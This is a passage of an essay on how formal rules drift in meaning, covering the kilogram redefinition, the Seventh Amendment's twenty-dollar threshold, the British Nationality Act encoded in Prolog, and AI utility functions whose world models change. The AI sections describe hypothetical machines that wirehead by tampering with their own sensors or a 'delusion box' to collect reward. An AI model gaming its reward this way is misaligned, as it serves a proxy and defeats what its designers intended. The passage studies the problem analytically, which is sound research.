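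In the short run, the change has made the best calibrations less precise. BIPM gives a typical uncertainty of 5 µg for calibrations against the old prototype and 21 µg for those against the consensus value. But the 12 µg adjustment corrects an estimate of the kilogram, and no such correction was possible while the prototype was right by definition. A laboratory that doubts the consensus can build its own instrument without borrowing anything from Paris. Few can afford to, but the method would still work if a war or fire destroyed every cylinder. Its users would only need to identify things like caesium atoms, and causal theories of reference work best for things of that kind.

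### Twenty dollars in 1791

The Seventh Amendment, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits at common law "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars" (Constitution Annotated, 2022). The number and how to compare it with the amount in dispute are as clear as ever.

"Dollars" is a little less clear. In *Surprising Originalism* (2018), Solum took the word to refer originally to the Spanish silver dollar. The law professor Michael Smith discusses this reading in smithblawg's *Originalism and the Meaning of "Twenty Dollars"* (2023). A modern court that accepted it could use the coins' silver content, their price at auction, or whatever Congress now calls a dollar. Smith finds that the possible thresholds run from $20 to about $7,000. The blogger James Heaney replied that "dollar" means whatever Congress defines it to mean, as the Constitution's clause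 on coinage suggests. If Heaney is right, the reference of "twenty dollars" has not changed.

Its purchasing power has collapsed. A table by the political scientist Robert Sahr, which York University hosts, gives a conversion factor of 0.044 for 1791, so $20 then bought about as much as $455 did in 2009. The Minneapolis Fed's price index stood at 644.7 in 2009, and its estimate for 2026 is 1001.3. Joining the two series gives:

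20 ÷ 0.044 × (1001.3 ÷ 644.7) ≈ $706

A sum of $20 today therefore buys roughly what 57 cents bought in 1791, a loss of about 97%.

Almost all of this loss is recent. Prices rose and fell sharply in the nineteenth century, but Sahr's factor for 1910 is again 0.044. A lunch can now cost more than $20, but when the Supreme Court applied the threshold as written in 1899, in a case that Justia reproduces, $20 bought slightly more than it had in 1791. At that point, a century of evidence suggested that a sum of money could safely preserve a judgement about which disputes are serious.

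Hamburger (2025), in *The Value of Jury Rights*, argues that the twenty-dollar threshold was never a measure of when a jury was worth having. In England, common-law courts heard claims above forty shillings, with a right to a jury, and local courts heard smaller ones. American states had similar minimums, and justices of the peace heard lesser cases without juries. Hamburger argues that the amendment copied this arrangement to protect juries in almost all civil cases, so a very low figure does no harm. Congress can respond to inflation by raising the minimum for bringing a suit in federal court. It has done so for suits between citizens of different states, which generally must involve more than $75,000.

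Hamburger's history makes it hard to read the clause as a calculation of costs and benefits. But even a jurisdictional minimum separates petty claims from the rest, and some states had raised theirs to keep up with inflation. Twenty dollars no longer separates petty claims from others. A 2005 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Hamburger quotes, argues that the Amendment's drafters knew about inflation and that courts should respect their choice of a fixed sum. It also concludes that the clause is now "incapable of modern application that is true to its historical purpose".

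If the clause was meant to exclude petty claims, this is purpose drift, and it happened without any change in what the clause's terms refer to. That counts against the claim that formalisation only moves drift into primitive predicates. The failure was gradual and is easy to trace to the words "twenty dollars", but it has not been repaired because only a constitutional amendment could change the number.

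### Choosing an index

An obvious repair is to let the sum rise with prices. Virginia had tried something similar in 1780, when paper money was losing its value. Hamburger quotes a statute that let a single justice of the peace decide cases worth up to two hundred pounds of tobacco, by weight, or the equivalent in paper money. A modern version might read:

threshold in year t = 20 × P(t) / P(1791)

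P is a price index, usually the cost of a fixed basket of goods in each year. The formula has no undefined words, but it introduces the symbol P, and someone must decide what goes in the basket.

Suppose a household in 1791 bought ten loaves of bread and ten hours of lamplight, at a dollar per loaf and a dollar per hour. A household today buys ten loaves at $30 each and a thousand hours of light at one cent each. The twenty-dollar threshold can be correctly adjusted for the change in prices using either basket. The 1791 basket cost $20 then and costs $300.10 now, so prices have risen fifteenfold and the threshold should be about $300. Today's basket would have cost $1,010 in 1791 and costs $310 now, so prices have fallen by more than two thirds and the threshold should be about $6.

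Real baskets of goods raise the same problem. Officer and Williamson, in *The Annual Consumer Price Index for the United States, 1774 to Present*, warn that new products, changes in quality and poor early records complicate a long series. Two consumer price series can also disagree. The Minneapolis Fed's table, which starts in 1800, converts $20 from that year to $393 today, while Sahr's factor for 1800, extended to 2026 as before, gives about $526.

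Consumer prices may also be the wrong thing to track. MeasuringWorth's *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount* converts George Washington's salary of $25,000 into modern money by several methods. Dividing its results by 1,250 gives the equivalents for $20:

| What the index holds constant | Modern equivalent of $20 in 1790 |
|---|---|
| The consumer goods it would buy | about $708 |
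| Its size relative to an unskilled wage or output per person | about $33,000 to $35,000 |
| Its share of national output | about $3 million |

A drafter should choose the first row if a serious claim is one that would buy a household a lot of groceries, and the second if it is one that would take a labourer weeks to earn. The third seems absurd for a private lawsuit, though it might suit a rule about which public works need a national vote. Williamson and Cain argue in *Defining Measures of Worth* that no comparison of worth over time has a clear answer until someone specifies the context. Indexing the clause would therefore require deciding what the twenty dollars were for, which the number alone does not specify. The first claim does hold here, because the interpretation moves into the new symbol.

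When the two ways of measuring h disagreed by one part in a million, physicists knew at least one contained an error, and they kept working until the gap narrowed. No experiment will narrow the gap between $708 and $33,000, because it doesn't come from a measurement error.

An index also needs somebody to keep collecting prices. The Idaho Department of Labor's table of US consumer prices (2026) lists October 2025 as "n.a." because a government shutdown had stopped the collection. A clause that used monthly figures would have had no threshold for that month unless its drafters had supplied a fallback. The missing prices cannot be collected later, whereas a laboratory that misses a month can weigh its cylinder in the next one.

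## The British Nationality Act written as a logic program

The twenty-dollar clause depends on a single sum of money, but most laws combine sums and dates with words about people. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, for example, whether someone is a British citizen depends mostly on when and where they were born and on their parents' status, though some conditions are as vague as "good character".

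In the summer of 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College described the result in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). The complete Act came to about 500 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program consists of rules of the form "A if B and C" and facts that have no conditions, such as "William is the father of Peter".

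### Section 1(1) as five rules

Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother was either a British citizen or "settled" in the UK. The section covers births from 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect. Slightly simplified, the Prolog version is:

1. x becomes a citizen on date d under section 1(1) if x was born in the UK on d, d is 1 January 1983 or later, and x has a qualifying parent on d.
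2. x has a qualifying parent on d if z is a parent of x and z is a British citizen on d.
3. x has a qualifying parent on d if z is a parent of x and z is settled in the UK on d.
4. z is a parent of x if z is the mother of x.
5. z is a parent of x if z is the father of x.

Prolog works backwards from a question. In a dialogue that Sergot and colleagues printed, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program has to show that Peter has a qualifying parent, so it looks for a parent and then checks that parent's status. When it has no rule or fact to settle a condition, it asks the user. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, that his father is William, and that William had the right citizenship just before the Act took effect. The program then confirms that Peter is a citizen. The user can type "why" to see which rule led to a question,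 or "how" to see the steps behind an answer.

The group needed several attempts to write the rules. Under a later section of the 1981 Act, a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, and another section allowed a child to become legitimate when its parents married. A man could become a child's father years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. The group also had to assume that a person covered by section 1(1) becomes a citizen at birth, because the Act doesn't give a time. They compared their rules to mathematical axioms. Mathematicians can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, but they can't justify the axioms as rigorously.

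### What "not" means in Prolog

Laws often state a general rule and then list exceptions. Prolog handles these with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q fails. For example, Peter is still a citizen if he became one earlier and has not since ceased to be one. Nobody has to prove that he never gave up his citizenship if the program cannot show that he did. This treats anything unknown as false, much as a passenger who sees no 3 a.m. train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one.

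The method caused trouble with abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". One condition in the Prolog rule was therefore:

not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]

If nobody knows who the parents are, the baby does not become a citizen, whether both "nots" have their ordinary logical meaning or both are negation as failure. With the ordinary meaning, they cancel out, so someone has to prove that a parent qualifies, and nobody can. With negation as failure, the program cannot show that a parent qualifies, so it accepts that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent, and the condition fails.

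Parliament intended the opposite result. To get it, the outer "not" has to mean a failure to show something, while the inner one has to state a fact about the parents. Sergot and colleagues worked around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only after both had been identified. If either parent is unknown, the program immediately treats the baby as a citizen.

This work also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are found later and neither qualified, the program withdraws the baby's citizenship, but the Act has no provision for that. The program does this because negation as failure lets new information cancel a conclusion, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

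Losing information can also change the answers. If a fire destroyed the register of people who had renounced their citizenship, a program that relied on the register would treat them as citizens again, even though none of its predicates had changed meaning.

### "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character"

The program replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms are left. Some of these are concrete, such as a person's date of birth. Others are vague, including "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest way of dealing with vague terms, which was to assume that they apply and to mention them in the answer:

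Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character.

This can't be the Peter in the printed dialogue, because a citizen by birth does not have to be of good character. That requirement applies to naturalisation, the usual way for an adult from abroad to become British, and to some other applications.

The answer also leaves out an official's judgment. Section 6 of the Act, which the Court of Appeal set out in *R (Al-Enein) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, allows the Home Secretary to naturalise an applicant only if "satisfied" that the person meets the requirements, and even then only "if he thinks fit". Unlike an Ethereum contract, which runs without officials, this program needs one to supply the value of its most important predicate.

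Sergot and colleagues suggested that a more sophisticated program might add rules of thumb, drawn from past cases, to reduce a vague term to concrete ones without covering every case. The Home Office already writes rules of this kind for its staff. Its current 62-page guidance, *Nationality* (2026), notes that the Act does not define good character. It lists things that normally count against an applicant, such as crimes, unpaid taxes, deception and breaches of immigration law, and tells caseworkers to weigh these against anything in the applicant's favour.

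### One applicant on three dates

Suppose a woman called Nadia entered the UK illegally in March 2014. She was an adult, she chose to come, and she has none of the defences that the guidance recognises. The Home Office gave her indefinite leave to remain early in 2020, and nothing else counts against her. The rule for naturalisation is roughly:

x meets the requirements if x has the required residence, x is of good character, x knows enough of the language and about life in the UK, and x plans to live there.

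Nadia meets all the other conditions, so everything depends on her character. The Home Office guidance describes how the approach to illegal entry has changed, and the result depends on when she applies:

| Date of application | Time since entry | Approach to her illegal entry | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 7 years | Counts against her if it was within the last ten years | Refusal |
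| May 2023 | 9 years | Caseworkers may disregard it, because she has indefinite leave and no new concerns have arisen | No refusal on this ground |
| May 2025 | 11 years | Counts against her however long ago it was | Refusal |

The 1986 program would give the same answer on all three dates: Nadia qualifies if she is of good character. The phrase "of good character" in the Act's schedule, *Requirements for Naturalisation*, is also the same on each date. The ten-year limit that counted against her in 2021 would have allowed her to qualify in 2025, but by then it no longer applied to illegal entry.

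This is criteria drift, because "good character" kept its dictionary sense while the test for it changed. It also fits the claim that formalisation moves drift into the primitive predicates. Unlike the slow changes in the meaning of "privacy", the latest change happened in a single day, when the Home Office published new guidance on 10 February 2025.

People noticed the change straight away because the Home Office had announced it. The logic program would not have revealed it. UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that handles applications, keeps a dated list of updates to the guidance. Wilson Solicitors, a law firm, received more than a hundred enquiries, many from people who had already passed the language and Life in the UK tests and were about to apply.

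Leaving "good character" undefined made the program less informative but kept it from being wrong. Suppose it had included a rule of thumb that an illegal entry more than ten years ago does not count against an applicant. In May 2025 the program would have output that Nadia qualified, with no condition or warning. An inspector could have traced the mistake to the number 10 within minutes, but only after someone thought to compare the program with the new guidance.

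### The Alibiari judgment

The courts had already given ministers wide discretion to decide what good character requires. In 2019 the Court of Appeal considered the case of Mr Al-Enein, who had stayed in the UK without permission for more than two years and worked during that time. According to the immigration law site EIN, Lord Justice Singh held that the Home Secretary could impose "an additional or extended requirement" about immigration breaches as part of the good character test.

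The 2025 guidance led to new legal challenges. Three of the claimants were refugees whose applications the Home Office had refused. In April 2026, the Home Office replaced the guidance and withdrew those three refusals. The High Court's *R (CBW & Ors) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) records that the three refugees and a fourth claimant then withdrew their claims, which left only Ahmed Alibiari's at the hearing.

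Alibiari left Egypt at 18, fearing persecution, and travelled through several European countries before entering the UK in 2016, hidden in a lorry. He later received refugee status and indefinite leave to remain. He mainly argued that the guidance led caseworkers to make unlawful decisions, because it did not allow for the possibility that a refugee was not morally responsible for entering illegally.

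The Divisional Court, a High Court panel of two judges, rejected his claim on 6 July 2026. According to Gherson's *High Court upholds Home Office's 'good character' policy of refusing citizenship* (2026), the judges held that the Home Secretary, not the courts, sets the standard of conduct for new citizens, and that she was entitled to tell caseworkers that illegal entry normally shows a lack of good character. They accepted that some people, such as victims of trafficking, may not be responsible for how they arrived, but thought it was enough that the guidance allowed for exceptional grants of citizenship. Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down important judgment on "good character" policy* (2026) reports that they held the description of what normally happens did not also have to mention exceptions.

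Alibiari also argued that the guidance discriminated against refugees and that the Home Secretary had neglected her statutory duty to consider equality. The court found no data showing that refugees fared worse than other people who had entered in the same way, and held that any difference would have been objectively justified. It also found that she had complied with the equality duty. Alibiari intends to seek permission to appeal, according to *Divisional Court Rules on Home Office Good Character Citizenship Policy* (2026), a summary by his solicitors, Duncan Lewis.

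On this reasoning, Parliament decided in the 1981 Act who sets the standard of character, not what the standard is, and that decision has not changed. So the Act does not preserve the moral views of 1981, though it isn't clear that Parliament ever wanted it to.

The April 2026 guidance also shows how hard it is to replace a vague term with concrete ones, because it makes "good character" more definite by using other terms that need judgement. Caseworkers should now normally disregard an illegal entry that was outside the person's control, and they must not refuse refugees solely for an entry covered by a legal defence. To apply these rules, they have to decide what was within someone's control and whether a refugee had "good cause".

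### Born eighteen days too late

The Act defines "settled" but not "good character", so the meaning of "settled" looks much less likely to drift. A person is settled if she is ordinarily resident in the UK and the immigration laws put no restriction on the period for which she may remain. The Act also defines "immigration laws", as the Immigration Act 1971 and any law with similar purposes, but it does not explain what counts as a restriction on the period.

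Before Brexit, a French citizen working in the UK could stay without a time limit, but only while she remained a worker or had some other right under EU law. For births before 2 October 2000, the Home Office treated such people as settled, so their children were British from birth, but for later births it generally did not. According to Landmark Chambers' *Does a child born in the UK to an EU national*, the Home Office said its understanding of "settled" had changed after decisions by the EU's court.

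Antoine Roehrig was born in the UK on 20 October 2000, eighteen days after the change. His mother was French and had come to the UK as a worker in 1995. If he had been born three weeks earlier, the Home Office would have considered him British. It refused him a passport, and he took the case to court.

The Court of Appeal ruled against Roehrig in *R (Roehrig) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024). It held that the British regulations on EU residents were immigration laws, because they had a similar purpose to the 1971 Act, and that a right to stay only while one meets a condition restricts the period of stay. The judges relied on an earlier case about a Sri Lankan man who had permission to stay only while he worked for his country's High Commission. Gherson's *Update on R (Roehrig) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court refused permission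 for a further appeal in July 2024.

In Prolog, the definition of "settled" would be something like this:

x is settled on d if x is ordinarily resident in the UK on d and not [the immigration laws restrict the period for which x may remain on d].

An official using a program with this rule would have faced the same question in September and October 2000 but given different answers. The definition of "settled" just moved the need for interpretation to a phrase that sounds technical and precise. With negation as failure, the program would also have classified any resident EU worker as settled if nobody had recorded the condition on her stay as a restriction.

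It is hard to say whether this was drift. New regulations on EU residents took effect on the same day, so part of the law around the Act had changed. But the Home Office had also concluded that its old reading was wrong. If it was, the Home Office had been misreading the Act since 1983 and was now correcting its mistake, which is hard for an outsider to distinguish from adopting a new reading.

The reasoning behind the correction also suggested that many people born earlier, who had held British passports for decades, were not legally British. Parliament fixed this with the *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act 2023*. The Act treats anyone who was using EU free movement rights in Great Britain or Northern Ireland between 1 January 1983 and 1 October 2000 as free of any restriction on their stay, a provision "treated as always having had effect". The Home Office factsheet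 *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act* (2023) explains that this created no new citizens and only protected people the government had long considered British.

So the practice came first and the text changed to match it. To reproduce this history, a program would need both the date in question and the date of the law it applies. For example, under Home Office practice at the time, a child born in London in 1990 to two French workers was a British citizen in 1995. On a strict reading of the Act as it stood in 2022, she probably was not, but under the law since June 2023, she always was.

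### "Father" after three Acts

The meaning of "father" has changed more than that of "settled", but the change is much easier to follow. In the 1981 Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children. The *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* replaced that definition for children born since July 2006. Their father is the husband of the woman who gave birth to them, or a man whom fertility treatment law treats as the father. If there is no such person, the father can be someone who proves paternity.

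The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 extended the definition of "father" again, so that the word in section 1(1) can now refer to a woman whom the law treats as a child's second parent after fertility treatment.

As a change in definition, this is far greater than anything that happened to "good character", but it isn't interpretive drift, because Parliament changed the text. Each amendment has a date and a published wording, and a programmer could replace the definition of "father" without touching the five rules for section 1(1). The risk is the same as with Lean's library, where a statement can look the same after someone changes a definition it depends on. Someone who read only section 1(1) would see the same word as in 1981 and could miss the change.

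### Open texture

The Prolog program treated a mother's identity as a fact that a user could supply. But soon after the Act took effect, women began giving birth to babies conceived from other women's eggs. Until then, the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth had always been the same person, so the word "mother" did not specify which one was meant. Under the 2002 Act, the mother is the woman who gives birth.

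In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture, the possibility that an unforeseen case leaves it undecided whether a term applies, however carefully someone defined it. He imagined an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had died. Nobody has, or has needed, a rule for whether to call such an animal a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" already has disputed cases, which a more exact rule can settle. Open texture can affect a word that has never had a disputed case, and no definition can rule out every future one.

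The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, most famously in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, so an official has to choose. Hart did not think this was entirely bad. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and until a case like the toy car comes up, they haven't had to weigh a child's fun against other people's peace and quiet.

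English courts can apply an old statute to new things because they treat it as "always speaking". In Roehrig's case the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Bingham, who saw no conflict between this rule and the rule that a statute's words keep their original meaning. His example was an old Act about dogs, which can never cover cats but can cover animals that nobody regarded as dogs when Parliament passed it and that people regard as dogs now. A program with a stored list of breeds would miss these animals, but one that asked a present-day user whether an animal is a dog would include them.

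Open texture leads to a serious objection to logic programs. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), the legal scholar Philip Leith argued that legislation does not contain clear rules that a programmer can simply translate, because the meaning of a legal rule depends on how people interpret and use it. Negation as failure makes this problem worse, because Prolog treats a predicate as false whenever it can't prove that the predicate applies, even in a case nobody foresaw, where an official might hesitate.

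Defenders of logic programs can reply that formalisation makes vague terms easier to find. Once a programmer has replaced every defined term with its definition, the terms that need judgement remain and anyone can list them. Sergot and colleagues handled official discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Home Secretary treat a period of twelve months as six years in special circumstances. They wrote one rule for the normal case and another with the added condition that the Home Secretary decides to apply it. This preserved the minister's discretion and showed exactly where it applied.

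The reply works well for "good character", which everyone knew was vague, but less well for "settled" and "mother". A programmer can flag only the terms she recognises as needing judgement, and open texture concerns cases nobody has thought of. A list of vague terms also doesn't show how officials use their discretion. If Nadia typed "how" after a refusal, the program could trace the result only as far as an official's answer of "no" on "good character".

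### Newer languages for law

Programmers have since designed languages for legislation. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced one in *Catala* (2021). Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code for each article next to its text, so they can see which code to change when a legislature amends an article. This would help if a legislature amended the definition of a word like "father", but not if the meaning of "good character" changed while the text stayed the same.

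Catala also handles exceptions more cautiously than Prolog. A rule has a default result and may have exceptions that override it. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing between them, and the programmer can see which two provisions conflict. Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on part of the US income tax and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official French implementation.

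They chose these laws because the laws are already close to being calculations. So is the driving-time rule that Guintchev and colleagues wrote in Gallina. Guintchev and colleagues also compare formal and natural languages against basic legal principles, and they list the lack of explicit reasons for decisions as a drawback of formal languages. The "how" command in the 1986 program was an early attempt to supply such reasons, though only for the steps the program itself carried out.

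Even a benefits calculation needs somebody's judgement. French family benefits go to whoever has "effective and permanent" care of the child. If separated parents both claim to have it, someone has to decide between them before the program can calculate the payment.

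## A utility function whose world model changes

The logic program for the Nationality Act relied on an official to judge "good character". A utility function is meant to work without officials, because it assigns a number to every outcome. But those outcomes are states in a model of the world, and a machine that learns will replace its model when it finds a better one.

A model's ontology is the kinds of objects and states it includes. A utility function defined on the states of one ontology has no values for the states of another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, defining temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition may no longer apply to anything.

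Goals about formal systems mostly avoid this problem. A programmer can state exactly what counts as winning a game of Go or adding a record to a database. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* contrasts these goals with "I have coffee", which nobody knows how to write as a formula about atoms without leaving an absurd loophole. Even if someone did, the formula would depend on a world model that contains atoms.

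### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc's test case is a machine in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past either end. Its sensor reads left end, right end or neither. The programmers want the machine at the right end, so they give square 4 a score of 1 and the other squares 0. The machine then learns that the corridor has five squares.

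Most people would now send it to square 5, the new right end. But programmers who wanted it three steps from the left end would have written the same utility function, and they would now want it in square 4. De Blanc grants that this second answer is possible but considers it a stretch.

His method is to translate the new squares into old ones. A mapping called φ takes each new square to the old square it most resembles, or divides it among several old squares with probabilities. A second mapping, φ⁻¹, goes from old squares to new ones. A computer searches for the pair of mappings that brings the two models' predictions as close together as possible:

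φ⁻¹ Tₓ φ ≈ T′ₓ for each action x, and A φ ≈ A′

Tₓ is the old model's prediction of where action x leads, and A is its prediction of the sensor reading. T′ₓ and A′ are the new model's predictions of the same things. It should be possible to predict a move in the new corridor by translating the starting square into the old corridor, making the move there and translating the result back. The search also requires the reverse, using the new model to predict moves in the old corridor.

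The fourth of the five squares, for example, maps to old square 3. Moving right from there leads to old square 4, which translates back to new square 5, the correct result. The machine's sensor and movements mean the same in both models, which rules out the kind of swap that gave Bob's protection to Carol.

The middle square is harder because it is two steps from each end, and no square in the old corridor was. Treating it as old square 2 leads to the false prediction that one step left reaches the end, and treating it as old square 3 leads to the same mistake on the right. De Blanc searched by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps any small change that improves the match. The search found several solutions, and the best of ten runs divided the middle square almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3.

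To carry the goal over, de Blanc composes the two functions. Each new square gets the average of the old scores, weighted by the mapping:

U′(new square) = Σ φ(old square, new square) × U(old square)

The table gives the result for the original goal and for a variation in which the programmers had wanted the second square:

| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was square 2 |
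|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect. In the variation, the middle square scores 0.503, which nobody chose. The score depends on how well the middle square substitutes for old square 2 when predicting moves, not on how much the programmers would have liked the machine to be there.

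The corridor looks the same from both ends, so swapping left and right throughout de Blanc's solution gives another that fits exactly as well but scores the middle square at 0.496 instead. Suppose the machine must choose between standing in the middle square for certain and a coin toss that puts it in square 2 or square 5, which is worth 0.5 on average. It takes the middle square under the first solution and the coin toss under the mirror image, so its choice depends on which solution the search happened to find.

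De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to start discussion of the subject. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical when there are many.

### Diamonds and token 6

A larger thought experiment, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. It measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal seems to leave no room for interpretation because chemists agree on what diamond is, unlike "harm", which people might argue about forever.

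Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their machine's model, every atom is a token with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is token 6. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. So that this formula always has something to count, the programmers let the machine consider only models in which the world consists of such atoms.

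The machine then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would keep counting diamonds. Changing the utility function to fit a new model in this way is called rebinding. The machine cannot do it, because none of the models it can consider contains protons. It has to explain the experiments using atoms alone, and the simplest explanation may be that a huge computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera.

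That hypothesis is absurd, but it fits everything the machine sees. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the computer, and its actions in our world are hard to predict.

Letting the machine consider nuclear models would not help unless somebody also rebound the utility function. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a world of indivisible atoms, and the formula finds no 6s in any other world. One plan would make ten tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is right and none otherwise. Another would make a single gram, but only if atoms are indivisible. The ten tonnes count for nothing and the gram counts for a millionth of a gram, so the machine chooses the gram. In general, if p is the probability of the old physics and c is the constant score of every world without token 6:

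expected utility of a plan = p × (its score under the old physics) + (1 − p) × c

The last term is the same for every plan. However small p becomes, only the improbable worlds affect the machine's choice.

A machine could run into this problem without discovering any new physics. A practical machine would need models at several levels of detail, just as an engineer thinks about wings when studying lift and about atoms when studying corrosion. It might adopt a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about nuclei, and a formula written for the old representation would no longer match anything in its model.

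### Whether carbon-14 counts

Rebinding "carbon" to "nucleus with six protons" corrects the physics, but it also counts carbon-14 as carbon, which the programmers had never considered. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, while carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who wants diamonds for their hardness might accept it, but someone who wants them to last for ever would not. Knowing all the physics of carbon-14 doesn't settle whether it is worth making.

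Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. Its author could stipulate this because neutrons were already known. Programmers who had only token 6 could not have done so, and their formula is equally consistent with including carbon-14 and excluding it. This is an example of what Waismann called open texture, even though the term looked as exact as any in science.

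The word "person" raises the same problem with more at stake. Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible can sort the world into people and everything else. Once she learns that minds have parts, such as planning, empathy and language, she has to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has some of these parts but not human language, is a person. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of these parts includes or excludes chimpanzees, even if its author considers it a technical update.

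### Scoring the sensor readings

One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility on what the machine senses. Its model of the world may change completely, but its camera still produces the same kind of signal. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner, works this way. It tries to maximise a number that arrives through a reward channel.

De Blanc rejected this approach because people who build machines care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for it. A machine rewarded for seeing diamonds through its camera can score highly by putting a picture of a diamond in front of the lens.

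*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a more exact version of this objection, by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a box that lets a machine alter its own observations. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 out of 1, and the machine thinks the box exists with probability p. Using the box is then worth at least p, because it gives the full reward if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore certain to be better once p exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%, and a machine that explores can become that confident.

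In such a machine, the meaning of the goal stays fixed, but the goal no longer serves its purpose. Even the fixed meaning depends on the hardware, because De Blanc's method assumes that the sensors never change. He leaves open what to do when somebody replaces them, which would be necessary over several centuries.

### Finding the goal inside a learned model

Hibbard proposes computing utility from the machine's model of the world. The machine first learns this model, and then a program searches it for something that fits a description the designers wrote.

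In one of his examples, the environment has three hidden on-off variables, and the sensors normally show the values of two of them. The machine scores a point whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The two visible values run through a repeating cycle of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the machine can infer that there is a third. The machine could overwrite its own sensors, but the cycle has a 1% chance of being disturbed at each step, so it would lose track of the hidden variable and score less. In a second example, tampering would lower the machine's average score from 0.875 to 0.5.

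This gives the machine a reason to keep observing the world, but it does not guarantee that the description will keep referring to the same thing. Hibbard notes that the description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If the machine later discovered a fourth variable that was also hidden, "the variable that is not observed" would no longer identify a single variable. Hibbard also expects the match to change in some cases as learning continues. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the machine will not choose to rewrite its utility function. This protects the text of the goal, but learning can still change what the text refers to, as happens to a charter in interpretive drift.

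For a machine in the real world, Hibbard suggests goals like "John Smith is healthy", with names, pictures and recordings to help identify Smith. He assumes that some algorithm can match these to the model but doesn't say how it would work. Identifying Smith seems manageable, but the designers would also have to hope that the model contained something close to what they meant by "healthy". "Healthy" is therefore a primitive predicate again, and its interpretation now depends on the matching algorithm.

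Another proposal is for the designers to show the machine photographs of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused the photographs. This resembles causal theories of reference and has a similar weakness. The stone helps cause a photograph, but so do the lamp, the camera and the jeweller. If some of the stones were glass, the definition would cover glass too. The machine's model would also need to represent causes in a form that a program could search. AIXI's models can be any computer programs that predict its inputs well, and nobody has a general way of finding "the cause of this picture" inside an arbitrary program.

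The machine could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure. This is safer than averaging over the possible meanings, which is what de Blanc's formula did with the middle square. But "programmer" is a term in the machine's model too. If the model defines programmers as things made of token 6, a machine that rebuilds its physics may no longer be able to identify them. The programmers will also die, so a project meant to last for centuries would need successors, or perhaps stored minds to act as judges.

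### Concepts that different learners share

All these remedies would work better if the new model were likely to contain the old concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, hopes that it usually will, because he hopes the world itself makes some concepts useful to any learner. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* concedes that a neural network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a human's, but describes this as unlikely. Children provide some support for Wentworth's idea. They can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into a fairly small number of things a word might mean.

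Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept is certain to be translatable. They consider two learners who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but nobody observes directly. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

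- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

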